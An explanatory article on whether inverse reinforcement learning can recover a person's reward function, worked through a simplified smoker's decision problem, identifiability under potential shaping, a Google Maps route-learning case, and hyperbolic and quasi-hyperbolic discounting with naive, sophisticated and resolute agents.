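# Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover the objective of a biased or time-inconsistent person

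## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person or other agent wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is attractive when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious formula for the reward.

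Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that attributes her smoking to a liking for it could predict every cigarette she lights and still be wrong about what she values.

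### A smoker's decision problem

IRL usually models the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour is observed) as facing a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. A drastically simplified example of a smoker illustrates all four.

On any day she is in one of two states, dependent or free. When dependent, she has two actions, smoke or abstain, and when free she has only one, to carry on. Transitions are the probabilities of tomorrow's state given today's state and action. If she smokes, she is dependent again tomorrow, and if she abstains, she is free tomorrow. After each free day she has an even chance of relapsing.

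A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, representing how much the person values it. Suppose a day of smoking is worth 1 to her and a day of abstaining, with its withdrawal symptoms, is worth 0. An observer knows these two values but not the value of a free day, and considers two candidate reward functions. A free day is worth 5 under R-quit but only 1 under R-smoke, the same as a day of smoking.

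Later rewards count for less. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Here γ is 0.5, which is absurdly impatient for a single day but keeps the arithmetic short. (People often discount in other ways, and then their preferences can reverse as time passes.)

The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows if she chooses well from then on. Under R-quit, a free day is worth 8 in total, so abstaining is worth half of that, 4. Smoking is worth 3, which is 1 now plus half of the 4 she could still get by abstaining tomorrow. Under R-smoke, smoking is worth 2 and abstaining 1. So she should abstain if R-quit is true and smoke if R-smoke is true, and in both cases the better action is worth 1 more than the other.

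What she actually does is her policy: a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

### From choices back to rewards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem. In the form that Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the evidence rarely settles on a single answer, and they compute a probability for each candidate instead:

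P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function R was before any choices were observed. P(choices | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that reward function would have made those choices. Computing the likelihood requires a behavioural model, which maps reward functions to policies and includes any psychological biases. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats an IRL problem as incomplete until someone specifies this model. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same policy, and more data alone cannot resolve this ambiguity.

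Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. In between, she makes mistakes, but the more value a mistake loses, the less likely she is to make it.

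With β = 1 and a margin of 1 between the actions, the smoker picks the better one with probability 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27. Suppose the observer sees her abstain, smoke and abstain on three days when she is dependent. The likelihood is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.73, about 0.144, under R-quit and 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.053, under R-smoke. If the two candidates were equally probable beforehand, R-quit now has a probability of 73%. If R-quit is her real reward function, the method favours the correct candidate after three observations.

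### When one of the choices is a habit

Suppose R-quit is true, but the next cigarette starts a habit, and she then smokes one each day only because she smoked one the day before. Each of these cigarettes divides the odds in favour of R-quit by e, about 2.7. After one, the candidates are equally likely again. After four, the probability of R-quit is 4.7%, and after ten the odds against it are about 8,100 to 1.

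Multiplying in one factor per day is valid only if each choice is independent of the earlier ones given the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir get this independence by assuming a stationary policy, one that does not depend on what the person did before. A smoking habit in which one cigarette leads to the next breaks this assumption. Ten cigarettes that all follow from one carry little more information about the smoker's values than that one did, but the formula counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

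The inference can fail even if the independence assumption holds. Suppose that habit takes over on a random half of her dependent days, and that on the others she chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Her policy is now stationary, and she smokes on 63% of dependent days. But Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, which she isn't doing on habit days. After 100 observed choices, the expected odds are roughly 480 billion to 1 in favour of R-smoke. In this example, more data favours the wrong reward function if habit governs more than about 32% of dependent days; below that, more data still helps.

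Estimating β from the data too, to measure how unreliable she is, makes matters worse in one respect, because the fitted model then predicts her smoking rate perfectly while describing her as a slightly erratic person who is content to smoke. R-smoke with β at about 0.55 predicts smoking on 63% of days, which is the observed rate, whereas R-quit with any positive β predicts smoking on less than half.

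### Noise, false beliefs and short horizons

The Boltzmann model treats a person's errors as random. With enough observations, an observer can then identify the better action because the person takes it more often. Evans and colleagues object that human departures from optimal choice are more systematic than the model assumes. A systematic bias recurs in the same direction and does not average out, so an observer who treats it as noise may conclude that the person does not want what she keeps failing to choose.

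Such departures can come from habit, from planning perfectly on a false belief, or from having true beliefs but looking only a short way ahead. In the table, "wants to quit" means that R-quit is the smoker's true reward function, and the values are those she would calculate herself.

| Smoker | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Smokes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, random error only | 3 | 4 | 27% of dependent days |
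| Wants to quit, habit on half of days | 3 | 4 | 63% |
| Wants to quit, looks one day ahead | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Wants to quit, believes abstaining never frees her | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Content to smoke (R-smoke), random error only | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The last three rows are the same policy. An observer who assumes a far-sighted and well-informed smoker will put all three down to R-smoke, however long the record. They would respond differently to help: correct information might change the behaviour of the woman with the false belief, for instance, and would do nothing for the contented smoker. (The false belief has to be a stubborn one, since she does abstain on 27% of dependent days and could notice that it worked.)

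Milder failures distort the inferred reward less. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents in random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had not finished learning their task, and others planned over a horizon slightly shorter than the problem required. The estimated rewards were substantially closer to the true ones than those from an earlier algorithm that assumed the demonstrator was optimal. This is good evidence that the Boltzmann model tolerates small lapses, but it does not extend to someone whose horizon ends before the benefit arrives, like the smoker in the third row.

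A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer about even ordinary choices. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a diner takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or she may have set out for a noodle shop she preferred, not knowing it was closed. When the reward function is already known, an observer can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead, though reward functions are rarely that obvious outside sport. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers took the reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, then estimated the servers' beliefs about which serves would win.

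### Origins, and a parallel field in economics

The mathematical idea is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). Rudolf Kálmán asked in 1964 which objective a given control system could be optimising, and control theorists have pursued "inverse optimal control" since. After Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and supplied the first IRL algorithms. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Because the set always includes useless reward functions (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), they favoured those that made the demonstrator's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

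Real demonstrations often don't score much higher than any of the alternatives. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that matched the demonstrator's average use of each feature, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and was otherwise as spread out as possible. In deterministic problems, this makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This resembles the Boltzmann formula but applies it to paths instead of single actions. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first turn, the action-by-action version can give the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy version gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh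 taxi drivers. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the actual one on average, compared with 72% for a simple travel-time model.

Economists had meanwhile developed almost the same method, called dynamic discrete choice. They usually use it to predict how people would respond to a change that has not happened yet. For example, one group estimated Danish households' preferences over cars and used them to simulate the effects of a lower tax on new cars. In the standard version, each action carries an extra reward that varies from day to day and that only the person can see. If these hidden rewards follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the person's choice probabilities, as seen by an outside observer, have exactly the exponential form above. Rawat and Rust show that this model is nearly the same mathematically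 as the later maximum-entropy method, once that method is extended to uncertain transitions.

The two models differ in what the randomness represents. Ramachandran and Amir treat a low-value choice as an error. In the economists' model, the choice is not an error, because on the days when the smoker lit up against her usual interest, she had a reason that the observer couldn't see. Counting her cigarettes can't show which interpretation is right, but the two have different implications for whether she would be grateful if someone took the packet away. Neither accounts for the habit or the false belief. Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people who are only boundedly rational, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from a mistaken belief.

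### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-recommendation model by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the demonstrations are 110 million training trips by people using the app's navigation. The fitted reward function has 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to individual stretches of road.

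A predicted route counts as correct only if it matches the driven route exactly. The baseline, which picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of driving trips worldwide. The learned reward function matched 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. The evaluation trips came from different dates than the training trips, so the learned function does predict drivers' choices better. That may be enough for Google if the aim is to suggest routes that people would take anyway.

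It is much weaker evidence about what drivers prefer. In nine test cities, and with the same form of reward function, a Boltzmann model matched 49.9% of trips, a maximum-entropy model 50.1% and the new method 50.3%. The new method treats drivers as weighing all routes over roughly the next ten steps and assuming the best path beyond that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may really plan this way, which is plausible, but all three models scored within half a percentage point of one another. The score barely distinguishes between behavioural models, and the inferred rewards depend on which model is used.

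The trips are also an unusual sample, because everyone had navigation running and some presumably followed the suggested route because it was on the screen. Some fitted rewards are plainly not preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the training procedure compensated with a large positive reward on the gated segment, which improved the predictions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even after heavy filtering of the trips, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. The exact-match score cannot identify these rewards. For example, if enough drivers avoid a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed, a penalty on the bridge will raise the score.

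## What it means to recover a reward function

Infinitely many reward functions would fit the smoker's behavior even if she had no habits, false beliefs or short horizons, was optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and discounted exponentially. This holds even if the observer knows γ, β and the transition probabilities, and has watched her long enough to know her policy exactly. The reward function is then only partially identifiable, which means unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. Whether that amounts to recovering it depends on how the candidates differ and what the observer wants to do with them.

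### One free number for every state

The smoker now has a third state, withdrawal, between dependence and freedom. If she abstains while dependent, she is in withdrawal the next day, and if she abstains again, she is free. She stays free until she smokes. Smoking in any state makes her dependent. Under her true reward function, R-freedom, a day of smoking is worth 1, a day of abstaining 0 and a free day 8. As before, γ is 0.5 and β is 1.

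| State | Action | Next state | R-freedom | Q under R-freedom | R-distaste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Smoke | Dependent | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Dependent | Abstain | Withdrawal | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawal | Smoke | Dependent | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Withdrawal | Abstain | Free | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Free | Smoke | Dependent | 1 | 3 | −13 |
| Free | Carry on | Free | 8 | 16 | 0 |

R-distaste describes a different woman, who gets nothing out of being free but dislikes cigarettes, and dislikes them more the further she is from dependence. She can always get a reward of 0 by not smoking and can never get more, so the future is worth 0 to her and Q equals the immediate reward. Q is therefore higher for not smoking than for smoking by 1, 5 and 13 in the three states. These margins are the same under R-freedom, so the two women behave identically, and both smoke on 27% of dependent days.

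R-distaste comes from a general recipe. In the Boltzmann model, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q values, so, as Rawat and Rust point out, behaviour identifies only those differences. Subtract any number Φ(s) from every Q value in state s and the policy stays the same. To find a reward function that produces the lowered Q values, recall that Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The value of each state has also fallen by Φ, so the new reward has to be

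R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. R-distaste uses the potentials 4, 8 and 16, which are the total values of the three states under R-freedom. For smoking when free, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 16 = −13. (The cancellation relies on exponential discounting at the γ she actually uses.)

A policy leaves one number per state undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains this by counting. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The smoker has six unknown rewards, but her policy supplies only three numbers.

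*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides general terms for describing such gaps. A behavioural model determines the reward function "up to" a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. For Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the set combines potential shaping with S′-redistribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes S′-redistribution as covering any difference that does not affect expected reward. For instance, if a free day leads to relapse half the time, a reward of 5 either way is equivalent to 10 for staying free and 0 for relapsing. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen.

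### Mistakes carry information

An optimal demonstrator leaves much more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose the observer already knows that smoking is worth 1 and absta​ining 0, and needs to infer only the value of a free day, x. If the smoker never makes a mistake, she always abstains, and the observer can conclude only that x is at least 4. Values of 5 and 8 million both fit. If the observer doesn't know the values of smoking and abstaining either, the useless all-zero reward function also fits.

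If she is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can learn more about her reward. She abstains on 73% of dependent days, which implies a margin of 1 between the actions. The margin is x/4 − 1, so x is 8. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because she would then choose at random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the maximum-entropy model in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and complain that the familiar example of the constant reward has misled people into thinking rewards are never identifiable.

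An observer learns more from someone who sometimes errs than from someone who never does, but only because the model assumes that errors that lose more reward are rarer. The observer must also know β to determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same behaviour.

### Which ambiguity matters

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that no experiment could remove from ambiguity that a different experiment might. They call the former representational. For an optimal agent, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting a constant and changing the units leaves the best policy the same in every possible environment. Nobody should mind failing to tell these apart. (A constant does matter if one of the agent's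 actions can cut the sequence of rewards short, and units matter if someone wants to add up the rewards of different people.)

The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when reward functions lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but different behavior in others. Amin and Singh's example is an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way, and an observer could find out which by moving the walls.

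R-freedom and R-distaste also differ in this way. In an environment where abstaining never ends the smoker's dependence, she should smoke under R-freedom, because she gains nothing by abstaining, but she should still abstain under R-distaste. If R-freedom is her true reward, an assistant that inferred R-distaste and hid her cigarettes would leave her with a total reward of 0 when she could have had 2.

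This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 proof that potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, because the proof assumes that the shaping formula is applied to the new transitions. Abstaining and staying dependent would then be worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the −1 for smoking, and she would correctly smoke. But that transition never happened in the original environment, so the observer could not have inferred the −2 from her behaviour, and the table has 0 for abstaining instead.

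The same problem has occurred in simulated robots. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which an algorithm learned to imitate a four-legged "ant" but failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of its legs, because the reward it had learned depended on how the intact body moved. A second algorithm, which estimated a shaping term separately and discarded it, recovered a reward with which the damaged ant learned to crawl. That method's guarantee holds only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

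Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. This supplies the missing numbers, but a bad anchor can produce the wrong reward function. The smoker's policy yields R-distaste if not smoking is worth 0 in every state, which seems a natural assumption. Anchoring smoking at 0 instead yields R-freedom minus 1 throughout, and that shift is harmless. Both results fit her behaviour perfectly. Some anchors are easier to defend, such as the one in a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust cite, where a reader who gives up on a story is assumed to get nothing more from it.

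Some predictions can be made without resolving the ambiguity. If a cigarette tax lowers the reward for smoking by 2 in every state, R-freedom and R-distaste still differ only by potential shaping, so they predict the same response. Their predictions can differ if the transitions or the discounting change.

### How close is close enough

The least demanding standard of success is that the inferred reward function gives the right action in most states. Suppose the observer thinks a free day is worth 3 instead of 8. The inferred function still gives the right action in two of the three states, withdrawal and free. But it gives the wrong action when she is dependent, and if she starts there and follows it, she never leaves and ends up with 2 instead of 4.

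Regret measures this loss directly, as the true reward lost by acting on the inferred function. Low regret is usually the more useful standard, because it allows disagreements that lose little reward but not those that lose a lot. Regret is zero if the inferred function leads to the right action in every state, as it would if the observer thought a free day was worth 100.

An observer may also want the inferred function to rank all policies correctly, in case the best one is unavailable. Suppose the smoker can become free, but on each free day she has an even chance of smoking. Starting from dependence, this attempt is worth about 1.6 to her, less than the 2 she gets from smoking every day. The function that sets a free day at 100, which had zero regret before, values the attempt at about 18 and so ranks the worse option higher. R-distaste would rank the two correctly, because potential shaping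 changes every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount.

The most demanding standard is a small distance between the reward functions themselves, once differences of scale and constants are out of the way. Amin and Singh rescale both functions to run from 0 to 1 and take the largest gap at any state. The advantage of this standard is that it carries over to new environments. If no reward is wrong by more than ε, no policy's total is wrong by more than ε/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) whatever the transitions. That is 4ε for the smoker and 200ε for someone more patient with a γ of 0.99. R-distaste fails badly here: whatever constant one adds to it, at least one reward is wrong by 7 or more. (The standards don't nest perfectly, since a small error can still swap two policies that are nearly tied.)

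Much of the early work falls at the low end of this scale. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier methods were meant to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments presented rather than generalise to new tasks. R-distaste is as good as the true reward function for mimicking behaviour in those environments.

### Watching under different conditions

Seeing the same reward function at work under different conditions can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove this for demonstrators who follow the maximum-entropy version of Boltzmann rationality, in which the value of an action allows for the randomness of later choices. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy and has those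 numbers as its values:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

To find the reward function, we therefore only need to find v. Suppose two people have the same reward function but different discount factors. The formula must give the same R for both of them, which yields one equation for every combination of state and action. The unknowns are two values for every state, one for each person. Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing" if the corresponding equations with the policies removed force at least one of the two sets of values to be constant across states. In that case, all reward functions that fit both people differ only by an added constant.

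The discount factor helps because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, weighted by γ. Suppose the smoker has a sister with the same tastes and a γ of 0.2. If R-freedom is correct, freedom is too distant to be worth much to the sister. Abstaining while dependent is worth 0.4 to her and smoking is worth 1.25, so she abstains on only 30% of dependent days. If R-distaste is correct, the future is worth nothing to either of them, and the sister abstains on 73% of dependent days, just as the smoker does. The two women's behaviour gives six equations in six unknowns, and solving them determines everything except a constant.

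Observing the person under different transition probabilities can also identify the reward function, but only if the probabilities differ in the right places. The environment where abstaining never works rules out R-distaste but doesn't single out R-freedom, because the transitions into and out of the free state are the same as before, and a potential on that state doesn't change her behavior in either environment. For example, the smoker might get 8 from the day in withdrawal that sets her free, 0 from every free day after that and −15 from smoking when free. She would then behave in both environments exactly as she does under R-freedom.

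Real data add sampling error, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can magnify it. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the same sampling error causes thirty times as much error in the estimate of how much better it is to be free than dependent. It also seems hard to find two people known to differ only in patience, so using different environments is more practical.

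Amin and Singh show that few environments are needed if the experimenter can design them freely and the agent acts optimally. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty for all the states at once, so seven rounds get every reward to within 1% of the full range. Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has this much control. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest 0. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left an average error above 5 on the worst-estimated square.

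A deadline can take the place of a second environment. As the end of a task approaches, the demonstrator has less future to consider, and on the last step only the immediate reward and any known final reward matter. Kim and colleagues study maximum-entropy demonstrators with a fixed horizon, deterministic transitions and rewards that don't change over time. A long enough horizon determines the reward function up to a constant if every combination of state and action can be reached from every other and the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor above 1. Someone who has to alternate between home and the office violates the second condition. Every possible schedule from a given start includes the same days at home, so adding 1 to every reward at home doesn't change their behaviour. An option to stay put fixes this, which is why Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist studying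 mice to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. The result can fail when transitions are random. For example, if the next state is random whatever the demonstrator does, a reward attached to states has no effect on behaviour.

These results are for finite sets of states, but the ambiguity remains in general state and action spaces, which can include continuous quantities such as the level of nicotine in the smoker's blood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, in a single environment with a finite horizon, two reward functions lead a maximum-entropy demonstrator to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to situations that have zero probability of arising.

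They also show that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. But their measure of error excludes differences that behaviour cannot reveal. If the features allow for both R-freedom and R-distaste, the measured error can fall to zero even though neither has been ruled out.

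### The assumption behind the theorems

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, γ and β, and that the demonstrator really does choose in the way the model describes. Behaviour in a single environment can never contradict this, because their formula supplies a reward function for any policy that gives every action some probability. It would supply one for the woman who smokes out of habit. (With no assumption at all about how she plans, the ambiguity is far worse.)

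Behaviour in two environments can contradict the model, because the equations may have no solution. The observer would then know that something is wrong with the model, but not what. Some biases never produce such a contradiction. Suppose R-freedom is the smoker's true reward function but she looks only one day ahead. She ignores where her actions lead, so she makes the same choices in every environment. A far-sighted woman would make those choices too if smoking while dependent and carrying on when free were both worth 0, abstaining were worth −1 and smoking when free were worth −7. An observer who assumes that the smoker is far-sighted will find that this reward function fits in every environment. If the environments vary enough, it will be the only one that does, up to a constant. It gives a free day the same value as a day of dependent smoking, when she actually values them at 8 and 1.

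## Agents whose preferences reverse over time

A person is time-inconsistent if she ranks the same future outcomes differently merely because time has passed. For example, a smoker may plan to quit on Monday and then smoke on Monday, although nothing has changed except the date. A smoker who looks only one day ahead is different, because she makes no plan that she could break. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which rules out time inconsistency. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, regard this assumption as a serious limitation, because a large psychological literature suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

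### Four discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight a person gives now to a reward that arrives t steps later, with d(0) = 1.

| Discounting | d(t) | Example | Weight at delays 0, 1, 2, 3 | At delay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | γ = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, bγ^t later | b = 0.7, γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 | 0.24 |
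| Cut-off (bounded planning) | 1 up to t = n, then 0 | n = 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Hyperbolic discounting removes a larger fraction of a reward's value in the early steps of delay than in later ones, whereas exponential discounting removes the same fraction at every step. In the example, the first step halves the value, while the step from 10 to 11 reduces it by only about 8%. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler function with a similar effect. It discounts exponentially, but also multiplies the value of every future reward by a present-bias factor b, so setting b = 1 makes it purely exponential. A cut-off function gives full weight to rewards within the horizon and none to those beyond it, much like a game-playing program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead.

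### A hundred dollars now or 110 tomorrow

Evans and colleagues illustrate a reversal with the discount function 1/(1 + t), where t is in days. Someone who discounts this way values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44, and she would rather wait the extra day for $110. On the 30th day, the values are 100 and 55 again, and she takes the $100. Her preference switches nine days before the first payment, when both options are worth 10.

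An exponential discounter choosing between $100 on day t and $110 a day later compares 100γ^t with 110γ^(t+1). The γ^t cancels, so however far off the payments are, she prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.909 and the $100 if it is below. If she takes the $100 today because her daily γ is below 0.909, she must also value a dollar a year away at less than a quadrillionth of a dollar. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can explain the same choice without such extreme impatience. With b = 0.9 and γ = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so she takes the $100. When the payments are a month away, they are worth $90 and $99, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

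### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far in the future it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved a more general version for agents that act in discrete steps.

Suppose a person is exactly indifferent between a reward of x at delay t and a reward of y one step later. Then x/y equals d(t+1)/d(t), where d(t) is the weight she gives a reward at delay t. After one step passes, both rewards are one step closer. If she is consistent, she must still be indifferent, so x/y must also equal d(t)/d(t−1). The same argument applies at every delay, so each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ, which makes discounting exponential. Conversely, if discounting is exponential,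 each passing step divides all the remaining weights by γ, so she still ranks her options in the same order.

Lattimore and Hutter also allow the discount function to change as the agent ages. The agent is then consistent exactly when, at every age, its weights on future dates are proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start. They prove that small departures from this rule, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret, judged by its original weights, is at most about the total amount by which the weights shift over time.

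Large departures from time-consistent discounting can be disastrous. In one example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. An agent that weighs only the current step and the next one always sees a larger reward at the next step. It plans to collect then, changes its plan when the time comes, and never collects anything.

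### The gym

In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits on the next step. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The discount function is again 1/(1 + t).

| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the gym door |
|---|---|---|
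| Go home without buying | 0 | not available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, but at the door, with the membership already paid for, it is better to go home. Exercising is worthwhile if the weight on the benefits is more than 16/30, or 53%, of the weight on the effort. This ratio is 67% at the start, when the benefits have a weight of 1/3 and the effort 1/2, but only 50% at the door.

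What she does depends on how she deals with the reversal:

- A naive agent does not foresee it. She makes the best plan by her current weights, takes the first step and then plans afresh. She buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees it and plans around it. She knows that she would go home from the door, so buying is worth −1 to her, and she goes home without buying.
- A resolute agent sticks to her first plan. She buys the membership and exercises, even though at the door she would rather not.

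By the weights at the start, the naive agent ends up with −1, the sophisticated agent with 0 and the resolute agent with 1.

The sophisticated agent would do better if she could bind herself. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for buying a membership and then going home. At the door, going home would be worth −2 and exercising −1, so she would exercise. Since she predicts this, buying is worth 1 to her at the start, and she would pay up to 1 for the contract. The naive agent would pay nothing for it, because she expects to exercise anyway.

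Under exponential discounting, all three agents behave identically. The plan that is best at the start is still best at the door, so the naive agent carries it out, the sophisticated agent foresees no reversal, and the resolute agent has no temptation to resist. In this example, buying the membership to exercise is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.59, and exercising once she is at the door is worthwhile if γ is above 0.53, so no value of γ makes her buy the membership and then go home.

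### Turning the three agents into behavioural models

Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all exist in any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. They restrict the task because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so even a small reward that continued forever would have infinite value. Naive and sophisticated agents can follow stationary policies, but a resolute agent may need a policy that depends on time, because her original weights may favour different actions in the same state depending on whether she reaches it early or late. An IRL method that assumes a stationary policy, like Ramachandran and Amir's, may therefore have the wrong model of a resolute agent.

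Ties create a difficulty specific to sophisticated agents. Suppose the benefits of exercise were worth 32 instead of 30. She would then be indifferent at the door between exercising and going home. Buying is worth 1.67 if she expects to exercise and −1 if she expects to go home, so she buys only in the first case. Both policies count as sophisticated. Skalse and Abate resolve this ambiguity by assuming that she splits ties evenly, which makes buying worth 0.33.

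Putting the resulting Q values into the Boltzmann formula gives noisy versions of the agents. In the original example with β = 1, the noisy naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and, once she has one, exercises 27% of the time. The noisy sophisticated agent, who foresees her reversals but not her random errors, buys 27% of the time. The sophisticated agent that Evans and colleagues model foresees both. She knows she might exercise by mistake, which makes buying less of a waste, so she would buy 39% of the time.

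### Changes of mind with other causes

Someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow may just be impatient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day, she would also choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, and she would make the same choice when day 30 came. Cheung (2024), in an entry for the *Encyclopedia of Experimental Social Science*, contrasts such consistent preferences with the reversals that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting produce.

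Even opposite answers to the two questions do not prove inconsistency if she gives both on the same day. She may want $100 today because her rent is due tonight, but be happy to wait for $110 next month. If she still wants to wait when next month arrives, her preference has not reversed. Her weights depend on calendar dates instead of delays, which Lattimore and Hutter's general theorem allows.

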